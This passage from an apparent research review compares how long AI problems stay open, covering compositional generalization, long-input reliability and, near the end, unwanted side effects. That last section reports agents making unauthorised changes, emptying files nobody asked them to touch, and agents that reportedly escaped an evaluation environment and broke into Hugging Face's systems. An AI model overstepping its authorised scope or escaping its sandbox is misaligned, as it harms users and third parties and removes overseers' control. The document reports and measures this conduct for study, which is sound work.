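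| First and latest best scores | BLiMP 69.2 to 86.1 and EWoK 51.9 to 58.4, both from baseline to winner in 2024 | Above the human reference on the median game by 2021 | 0.50 percent to 62.7 (Standard) or 99.9 (Provider Adapter) in six months |
| What remains | World knowledge from little text | Individual games below human level | Open-ended settings, changing rules |
| Outcome | Still open within the budget; worked around in practice with more text | Much reduced (provisional) | Much reduced, or solved with the Provider Adapter |
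| Effort and commercial demand | Yearly competition since 2023; demand grows as new text runs short | Years of research; useful where trials are slow or costly | Very strong demand |
| Opponent | No | No | No |
| Moving target | No, if the word budget and tests stay fixed | No | Not within ARC-AGI-3, though the foundation plans harder successors |

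## Compositional generalization

Compositional generalization is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) gives the philosopher Zoltán Szabó's example that anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should also understand "brown cat". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability because they learn associations instead of rules, and are therefore poor models of the human mind.

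The ability consists of systematicity, which is recombining known parts, as with the brown cat, and productivity, which is handling expressions longer or more complex than any seen before. A network can have one without the other, so a test of systematicity alone can't show that the problem is solved.

### SCAN and its first scores

Researchers tested small networks for systematicity over the next three decades, with mixed results. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) then introduced SCAN, which became the most popular test. A network reads a command in simple English and writes out the corresponding actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP four times, a full turn with a jump after each quarter turn. The grammar uses 13 words and produces 20,910 commands.

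Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were the leading tool for machine translation at the time. They tried 180 designs on each of four splits, or ways of dividing the commands between training and testing.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best score, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 percent of all commands | The other 20 percent | 99.8 |
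| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| "Jump" | "Jump" by itself, and commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2 |

In the last two splits, which look alike, the networks had more relevant training data for "turn left" than for "jump". The action LTURN also occurs in the outputs for training commands such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurs only in the output for "jump". When Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands with "jump" to the training set, the score rose to 38.3 percent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 percent. The networks could learn to use the verb, but they needed many examples, whereas a person would presumably need none.

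Part of the difficulty came from the test. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network that sees "jump" only in isolation may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80 percent of the length test uses a single pattern, "around left thrice" or "around right thrice", which needs 24 actions and so never occurs in training. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization it was designed for. Networks that did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of turning actions into commands.

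Recurrent networks still failed on better splits. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested them only on new arrangements of words that they had already seen in many commands. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, another common design, did better but made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

### Two ways of passing SCAN

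The first approach changed the model's prompt but not its weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt show a model how to write out its reasoning before it answers. On SCAN's length split, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 16.2 percent with chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7 percent without it. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) had the model break each command into parts first. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in that order, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next. The score rose to 99.7 percent, with 13 errors in 3,920 commands.

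However, the people who wrote the prompt had already worked out how to split the commands. They gave the model eight examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them, which they chose to cover everything a SCAN command can mean. Eight were enough because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) notes. The model could also answer in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a separate program expanded, so it never had to write 48 actions in a row. On another task, joining the last letters of a list of words, accuracy with the same method fell from 94 percent for four words to 74 percent for 12.

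The second approach changed the training. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) trained a small network on 100,000 exercises, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Each exercise gave the network a few instructions with their correct outputs, then asked it to carry out new ones. Because the words changed meaning from one exercise to the next, the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to learn how to work out meanings and combine them.

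Lake and Baroni gave 25 people and a neural network the same test with invented words. The people followed the underlying rules in 80.7 percent of their answers and the network in 82.4 percent. The human errors support an old reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, that people follow rules less consistently than it assumes. For the SCAN benchmark, Lake and Baroni created training exercises by swapping the meanings of words. This cut the error rate on the "jump" split from 99.27 percent to 0.22 percent, but the network got every answer wrong on the length split.

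Each method supplied something that SCAN was designed to test networks without. Zhou and colleagues supplied the rules for splitting up a command, and Lake and Baroni supplied practice in using a word after seeing it once. People also get practice, and Lake and Baroni note that people need years of education to learn mathematics, logic and programming. But they also say that their method does not automatically extend to forms of generalization that the network has not practised. The results show that networks can compose when somebody prepares them for a particular kind of composition, which is less than Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

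### Failures at greater depth

Even much larger models had trouble with longer calculations. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and that its accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It then solved almost all problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every intermediate step. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen in training.

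They also argued that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it completes ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time and 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores are out of date, but this arithmetic applies to any system that doesn't check its work.

A newer result suggests that chaining tasks adds difficulty beyond that of the individual tasks. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, selected 87 tasks that their 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5 percent of the time, then chained four at random so that the model had to solve each one to receive the next. The model finished 55.2 percent of the chains, compared with the roughly 90 percent expected if only the individual error rates mattered.

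### Scale and coverage

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger models and more data can help models generalize to new combinations of components, not just match more cases they have seen. They built families of tasks by adding together small components called modules. Choosing three of 16 modules gives 560 combinations, and choosing six gives 8,008. They trained standard networks on some combinations and tested them on others. With enough training tasks and enough neurons, the networks performed almost perfectly on the unseen combinations, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of combinations.

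Redhardt and colleagues also proved that the number of neurons needed to approximate a whole family grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every combination would need exponentially more neurons, so the general solution is much simpler for large families. Their experiments suggest that training tends to find the general solution.

This works only if the training tasks cover the modules well. A network cannot learn a module that never appears. In the main family of tasks, the modules also have to be connected, meaning that no group of them appears only apart from the rest. Real data can leave large gaps. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) points out that some plausible word pairs, such as "melted" and "apple", rarely or never appear together even in a set of 400 million captioned images. In its experiments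 with image models, more pictures of the same combinations didn't help, but a wider variety of combinations did.

Success on a new combination can also be misleading. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply several functions in sequence. One function sorts the letters of a string and another returns the most common letter. These two give the same result in either order, so a model that has practised one order can get the other right without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences that always give the same result equivalent.

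They then tested models on sequences with and without equivalents in the training data. When no test sequence had an equivalent, models trained only on final answers scored 0 percent, even on sequences of two functions. With a more varied set of functions, accuracy rose from near zero to between 70 and 80 percent as more of the test sequences had equivalents in training. Models that also trained on the intermediate results were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length, with or without equivalents. But both kinds of model were less accurate when functions appeared in different positions from those in training.

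Redhardt and colleagues also trained their networks only on final answers. Their result probably differs from the zero because their modules are added together in one step, while each function in a sequence needs the result of the one before. Scale and coverage may be enough when modules are added together, but sequences may also require the model to work step by step.

Pruthi and colleagues found the same effect in a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy improved substantially on programs for which its training had included another version of the same function, and only minimally on the rest. They do not claim that equivalence explains the whole improvement, because real programs differ in many ways that they could not control.

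### Systems built around a model

Zhang and colleagues moved some of the composition out of the network. Their harness keeps a long text outside the model's input and lets the model write code that sends pieces of the text to fresh copies of the model. Each copy receives a short, familiar kind of question, even if the task as a whole is new. This is the same principle as least-to-most prompting, except that the model learns through reinforcement learning how to divide the task. After training on short tasks, the system handled versions two to 64 times as long, and its performance on them improved more than that of the model alone.

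For the chains of four tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained the system to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself. This raised the share of completed chains from 55.2 to 77.5 percent. Suggesting the strategy in the prompt, without this training, lowered the share to 47.2 percent. Learned strategies also carried over poorly to tasks with a different structure. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score from 46.1 to only 48.5. The average reached 58.5 after training on artificial tasks that another AI model had designed to suit each benchmark.

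A model could also use its answers to small problems to teach itself to solve larger ones. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tried this with small networks and found that it works only if the small answers are reliable and the rule for joining them is right. A network that initially found its way through 99.4 percent of single rooms eventually averaged 80.9 percent on grids of two to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9 percent reached only 19.4 percent. For addition, joining the digits of 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 correctly gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377. But this rule ignores carried digits, so joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 33105 for 1160 + 2245, where the right answer is 3405.

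### What the rise on ARC-AGI-2 measures

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) is the ARC Prize Foundation's second set of puzzles about inferring rules from coloured grids. The best score was 3.0 percent in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI self-reported a score of 95.0 percent.

Many of the puzzles involve several interacting rules, so a high score requires composition. But the solver also has to discover the rules, so the low scores of 2025 could equally have come from failing to find them or failing to combine them. With SCAN, the tester controls what a network has seen, whereas outsiders don't know which puzzles a commercial model was trained on. Even an unpublished puzzle can be equivalent, in the sense of Pruthi and colleagues, to one that a developer generated for training. The rise from 3 to 95 percent therefore shows that models can now solve puzzles with combined rules, but not how many of those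 combinations were new to them.

### Harder tests under the same name

Compositional generalization remains unsolved, although models have passed several tests of it. In 2020 researchers introduced CFQ, in which models turn complex questions into database queries, and COGS, in which they turn sentences into logical forms. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that more training data helped, but composition remained difficult at every training set size. After models passed SCAN with least-to-most prompting, *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* extended the method to harder questions. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network made errors on only 0.87 percent of the COGS items that tested new words, but it failed every item with new and more complex sentence structures.

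CompoST (Schmidt et al., 2025) tested language models on turning questions into database queries. It scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong answers. The score fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09 as the test questions differed more from the examples. Even when the input contained every part a model needed, the score never exceeded 0.57. ARC has a similar history, with two sets of puzzles followed by the games of ARC-AGI-3.

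Some of these changes corrected faults. For instance, the additional SCAN splits removed a reasonable excuse for failing. Others raised the standard by requiring longer sequences or more complex sentences. A further change, proposed by Pruthi and colleagues, would count a combination as new only if it computes something that no training combination computes. That is a sensible rule for future tests, but applying it to old ones could turn some past successes into failures.

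How long the problem appears to have lasted depends heavily on the choice of test. Scores on the "jump" split rose from 1.2 percent in 2017 to above the pass mark in 2022, which took about five years. ARC-AGI-2 took 16 months, by OpenAI's figure. But if all the tests count as one problem, compositional generalization has been open for 38 years. Nobody was trying to defeat the systems, and no safety agenda had a heading for the problem. It stayed open because researchers set harder tests whenever a method worked. These differences in duration are another reason to define problems equally broadly on both lists.

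### The problem record

The "jump" and length splits of SCAN have different outcomes. A standard network passes the "jump" split after suitable training, so that problem counts as solved, but only provisionally, because the result has yet to be confirmed on unseen tasks of the same kind. The length split counts as worked around, because GPT-3 passed it in 2022 only with human-written rules. A current model might well pass without help.

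| Field | SCAN | ARC-AGI-2 | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year named | 1988 (Fodor and Pylyshyn) | 1988, for the part that involves composition | 1988 |
| Label date | None in the three agendas | None in the three agendas | None in the three agendas |
| Frozen test | "Jump" and length splits, 2017; one pattern dominates the length split | Grid puzzles, 2025; possible training on similar puzzles | None; each test covers a part |
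| First and latest best scores | "Jump" 1.2 to 99.8 percent; length 20.8 to 99.7 with worked examples | 3.0 to 95.0 percent (OpenAI's figure) | No comparable scores |
| What remains | Longer sequences without supplied rules | Confirmation on puzzles the developer could not have seen | Deep sequences, new structures, gaps in training data |
| Outcome | "Jump" solved (provisional); length worked around | Much reduced; solved if confirmed | Still open, with partial workarounds |
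| Effort and commercial demand | Steady research since 2018; little direct demand | Strong interest from AI companies | Decades of research; strong demand for systems that complete long tasks |
| Opponent | No | No | No |
| Moving target | No | No, though a harder test has followed | Not by definition, but researchers have repeatedly raised the standard |

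## Reliability over long inputs

Reliability over long inputs is the youngest of the four main unclaimed problems, because until recently language models could not take long inputs. A model's context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can process in one request. The window must hold the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own reasoning. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers had often trained models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and that windows of 100,000 tokens had appeared by 2023. GPT-6 Astra has a window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

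A model that accepts a long text may still use it badly. In a Transformer, doubling the input length roughly quadruples the computation and memory needed for attention, the step that relates each token to the others. Faster chips and better algorithms made long inputs practical, but a model also has to learn to use them, and most of its training may involve short texts. MPT-30B, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then on 50 billion in sequences of 8,192, its full window, so only about 5 percent of its training tokens came in sequences that long.

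### How passages compete for attention

When a model is about to write the next word, attention gives every earlier token a score for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Tokens with larger shares have more influence on the output. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of the evidence, the part of the input that contains the answer, as

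share = e^s ÷ (e^s + Σ e^sⱼ)

Here, s is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Because the scores are exponents, one passage that closely matches the question can outweigh thousands that don't. The table shows this with invented scores.

| Score of the evidence | Rest of the input | Share of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 tokens with score 0 | 96% |
| 10 | 1,000 tokens with score 0 and a rival with score 10 | 49% |
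| 10 | 32,000 tokens with score 0 | 41% |
| 8 | 1,000 tokens with score 0 | 75% |
| 8 | 32,000 tokens with score 0 | 9% |

The single rival takes as much attention as about 22,000 unrelated tokens. The last two rows show that length also has a larger effect when the evidence matches the question less closely. A real model calculates many sets of scores in parallel and can learn to give unrelated text very low scores, so length may affect it less than it does here.

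### From "Lost in the Middle" to NoLiMa

Liu and colleagues tested whether a passage's position in the input affects how well models use it. They gave models 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the passages that a search program ranked most relevant among those without the answer. Models did best when the right passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 percent of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage and 56.1 percent when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages. Versions of the same models with longer context windows performed almost identically on inputs that fitted in both windows.

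Developers adopted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. The model must retrieve one sentence hidden in a long text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the hidden sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text. Its test instead uses pairs of statements about novels, written by people who had read the books.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, kept artificial text but added harder tasks, such as picking out one needle among many similar ones, following a chain of assignments like "X2 = X1", and finding the most common words in a list, which requires the whole input. They tested 17 models on 13 tasks and defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which it still scored above 85.6 percent, the score of an older model on short inputs. All 17 had claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only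 ten were effective at that length. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 fell from 96.6 to 81.2 percent and Qwen2 from 96.9 to 53.7, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 96.7 to 94.4. Competition from similar needles also lowered scores. When the haystack consisted entirely of them, Yi-34B lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, often returning a value that appeared near the right one.

Many of these questions repeat words from the passage that answers them, so a model can find the passage by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. *NoLiMa* tested 12 models with claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of them scored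 less than half of what they had scored on short inputs, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 scored below 50 percent on longer inputs, according to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*. Modarressi and colleagues think passages without matching words are harder to find using attention, which fits the last two rows of the table above.

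Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's score fell from 30.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 percent at 32,000. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence they relied on, which helps distinguish failing to find a passage from failing to understand it.

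### Length or competition

Longer inputs usually contain more passages that a model could mistake for the one it needs, so a falling score doesn't show whether length or these passages caused the drop. Yinuo Liu held the length fixed and changed only the text around the needed passage. Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters read a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and later had to give the code. When the rest of the input was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored at least 96 percent at every length up to 32,000 tokens. When the rest was similar statements about secret codes, the model scored between 11 and 21 percent at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

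Nearly all of the drop in performance came from statements that gave the river a different code. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97 to 100 percent when there were no such statements and 25 to 52 percent when there was at least one. The share of attention that went to the evidence accounted for 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much performance fell, while length accounted for at most 8 percent.

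But if one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7306, nothing in the input shows which is right, so a person would have to guess too. Inputs of about 32,000 tokens contained an average of 50 such contradictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contradictory text does more harm than neutral text of the same length, but poor evidence that the models missed something a careful reader would have found. Statements about the codes of other things, which leave the right answer clear, did little harm in short inputs, and Liu did not measure their effect separately in longer ones.

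Other experiments added competing text but kept the correct answer in the input. *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages chosen by a search program lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) surrounded the correct record with others that had nearly identical names. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about three points, which could be chance. It always cited the correct record, so its mistakes came from misreading that record.

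Neutral text seems to do little harm to larger models either. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), GPT-4o answered questions just as accurately after 32,000 tokens of unrelated text as without it.

Length itself may still impair reasoning. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues (2025) hid the added text from a model's attention but kept the positions it would have occupied, and scores still fell. Yinuo Liu repeated this with exam questions, and scores fell by 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. In the task with secret codes, however, hiding neutral text lowered scores by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower them. Models rarely encounter such gaps in position during training, so the gaps, rather than length, may lower the scores. Liu tested exam questions with visible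 added text only up to about 4,000 tokens, so it is still unclear whether length itself impairs reasoning over longer inputs.

### Questions about long documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how well models answer questions about collections of documents. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so every question had a known answer that no model could have memorised. Some questions required one fact, and others required facts from several documents. A third kind asked about things the documents never mentioned, to test whether the model would invent an answer. Roig tested 35 models whose weights are publicly available, running each eight times at each of four randomness settings.

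Of these models, 26 were tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one scored lower on the longer input, and the median drop was 10.4 percentage points. The 11 models also tested at 200,000 tokens scored an average of 23.9 points lower there than at 32,000. The table gives overall accuracy for four models, in percent.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
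| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | Not tested |

GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7 percent of questions about things missing from the input at 32,000 tokens, and to 72 percent at 200,000. No model kept this rate below 10 percent at 200,000 tokens. Accuracy fell most on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93.1 to 60.7 percent on these questions, but still answered 81.7 percent of single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens.

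These results show what a user of such models would experience, but they don't show whether length or competition from similar documents is the cause. A longer collection contains more documents written from the same templates, and so more near-matches for any question. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, tested no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the median is weak evidence about the most capable systems.

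### Long searches and long agent tasks

As an agent works, its context window fills with search results, web pages and its earlier reasoning. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on questions that can take dozens of searches. The models often gave up, or gave a low-confidence wrong answer, long before their windows were full. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, 58.2 percent of GLM-4.7's attempts ended this way. Asking the model to continue reduced that only to 57.8 percent.

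Shortening the context worked better. When GLM-4.7 summarised its work each time the context reached 32,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 33.8 to 49.0 percent. But it made more than twice as many searches and other tool calls, so some of the gain may have come from the extra effort. Xia and colleagues describe these methods as a way to keep a model exploring. Longer attempts also tend to involve harder questions, but Xia and colleagues found that models stopped early even on questions they usually got right.

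In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) instead blames the number of steps. In one task, an agent follows a chain of links, each visible only after the agent inspects the one before. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with chains of two or four links, but only 67 percent of the time with eight and 27 percent with 16. None of the nine models succeeded more than a third of the time with 16 links. In three other tasks, when Mittal shortened the history that the agent could see, success fell faster as the number of steps grew. Putting all the steps in one message did not significantly change the rate of decline.

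The two results on shortening may differ because a long search leaves behind many failed attempts, which a model can do without, whereas each step in Mittal's tasks depends on earlier ones. Most of Mittal's models are small or old, and the projections to real work need caution. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 percent success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 percent. Averaging over models of very different reliability could explain the discrepancy.

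### Scores of the latest models

The most advanced models do much better at finding things in long inputs. OpenAI's MRCR test gives a model a long conversation in which a user repeats the same request, such as for a poem about a given subject, and asks the model to reproduce one particular reply. The replies are as similar as possible, but the order of the requests determines which one is correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these scores for the version with eight identical requests.

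| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to a million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Scores on this test have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 percent at a million tokens, up from about 18.5 percent for earlier Claude models, according to the website Aigazine.

Willison (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs. However, OpenAI built both the test and the models, and it reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort.

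Reasoning about a long input has lagged behind. In GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, a model reads a long list of the links in a network and must name the points that a given number of steps would reach. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first, with 80.0 percent on inputs above 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 was next with 61.5 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 45.4 percent.

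### A young problem and a growing window

Catastrophic forgetting has been on record since 1989, but models' failure to use long inputs well only since about 2023, so nobody can yet know whether the newer problem will last for decades. A fair comparison would measure how much of each problem remained three years after somebody named it. In a Kaplan-Meier table, the long-input problem can contribute only to the estimates for the first few years. Its starting date also depends on how broadly one defines it. Hsieh and colleagues liken the needle test to associative recall, in which a system retrieves a stored item from a cue, and cite work on such recall from 1982.

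The input length that models are expected to handle has also grown quickly. Hsieh and colleagues ran their main test up to 128,000 tokens in 2024, and Astra's window is about eight times as long. If the problem is defined as the gap between the window a developer advertises and the length a model can use reliably, every larger window can reopen it. As with any target that moves with a system's ability, the researcher should therefore fix the length along with the pass mark, so that the problem can be solved for good.

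Long inputs can also make a model lose track of its instructions. In the study that found no harm from unrelated text, GPT-4o kept only 71 percent of its usual accuracy when its task appeared just once, at the top of a 32,000-token conversation that went on to other subjects. When the researchers repeated the task, the model's accuracy returned to normal. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes lost track of the original request or its constraints when a user sent new directions during a task. Models have also relied on compaction (summarising their work when the context window fills), which can leave out details. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can now keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

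An agent that loses track of an instruction to ask before deleting anything may destroy a user's files. OpenAI discusses lost constraints under professional work, separately from alignment. Safety researchers could easily classify the same failure as a safety problem, just as forgetting came to be classified as one in January 2026 because it can erase safety training.

### The problem record

Astra's 96.3 percent on MRCR is above the pass mark of 95, but the problem counts as only provisionally solved until somebody confirms the result on tasks OpenAI could not have seen. On GraphWalks, the best listed score before Mythos Preview was 61.5 percent, so the first best score was presumably no higher. Halfway from 61.5 to 95 is about 78, and Mythos Preview scored above that. NoLiMa was still open when Modarressi and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025. The later scores above come from small models,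 so the researcher should censor the problem at that date unless she can find a score for a current leading model.

| Field | Finding one passage among rivals | Matching by meaning | Reasoning across the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year named | 2023 at the latest | 2025 at the latest | 2024 at the latest |
| Label date | None in the three agendas | None in the three agendas | None in the three agendas |
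| Frozen test | MRCR v2 with eight requests, 512,000 to a million tokens | NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens | GraphWalks above 128,000 tokens |
| First and latest best scores | First best score uncertain, but earlier Claude models scored about 18.5 percent (Aigazine's figure); latest 96.3 (OpenAI's figure) | 69.7 percent for GPT-4o in 2025 | At most 61.5 percent at first, 80.0 by May 2026 |
| What remains | Independent confirmation | Tests of current leading models | Combining many documents, long searches, long tasks |
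| Outcome | Solved (provisional) | Open in 2025, then censored | Much reduced (provisional) |
| Effort and commercial demand | Intense since 2023; companies want models that can read whole archives | Steady research since 2025 | Strong demand for agents that can work for hours |
| Opponent | No, though somebody could plant misleading passages | No | No |
| Moving target | Only if the required length grows with the window | Only if the required length grows with the window | Only if the required length grows with the window |

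## What became of the problems on early AI safety lists

The 2016 agenda was mostly about reinforcement learning agents that begin with no knowledge of the world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of its problems into small games on a grid, which gave researchers something to measure. By 2026 most tests involved language models that write code, send email and operate computers, so no single score covers the whole period. Researchers can still track four of the five original problems across that change. The fifth, scalable oversight, depends on how a system's ability compares with its supervisor's and needs a different kind of test.

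### Unwanted side effects

Amodei and colleagues attribute side effects to what an objective leaves out. Their example is a cleaning robot that loses no reward for knocking over a vase, because its objective doesn't include the vase. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but she can't list everything else in the room that the robot should leave alone.

A general penalty for changing the environment is hard to define, even though it sounds simpler. A robot that loses reward whenever the room differs from its starting state would also try to stop people from moving things. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can itself cause harm, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. If she penalised the robot's power to affect its surroundings, it might break a vase so that it could no longer break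 it later.

In the first tests, two standard learning algorithms earned high reward in the side-effects gridworld but scored badly on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used the same kind of world to test a method for limiting side effects. In one game, an agent on its way to a goal can push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. The grids were small enough for the researchers to specify exactly what counted as damage, which nobody can do for a real setting such as an office.

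Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so designers no longer have to tell them that breaking a vase is bad, but the models still make changes that users haven't authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorised. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of runs. They did worst on ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's email about a plan when she had sent two with the same subject. The instructions told the models to ask in such cases, but they acted first 38.8 percent of the time. On the other tasks, they made unauthorised changes in 8.4 percent of runs.

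Coding agents are much less likely to overstep when a request states its limits clearly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on ordinary chores, such as tidying a folder that holds some junk and the only copy of a company's passwords. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped. With only that passage deleted, it overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs. The rate also depends on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs inside a program that asks the user before continuing, and in up to 27.7 percent inside more permissive ones.

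Agents do damage far more often on tasks chosen to provoke it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, had one AI model make small changes to coding tasks until another model both solved the task and did some damage. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run twice without adding them again. The agent achieves this by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change. Four leading agents completed 95 percent of the 150 selected tasks on average, but only 37 percent without doing the damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* uses tasks on which weaker models had already caused harm, so these figures don't measure how often agents do damage in everyday use. They do show that stronger models fail in many of the same ways.

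Agents have also exceeded their authorised scope outside such tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the evaluation. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has found the same problem. Nobody has published the number of test runs, so the rate can't be calculated even if the figure is right.

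A researcher scoring side effects should count only runs that finish the task without an unauthorised change, because a model that does nothing causes no side effects. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model by this measure, scored 85.5 percent on the office tasks. The pass mark is 95 percent, so the problem of side effects is still unsolved.

### Reward hacking

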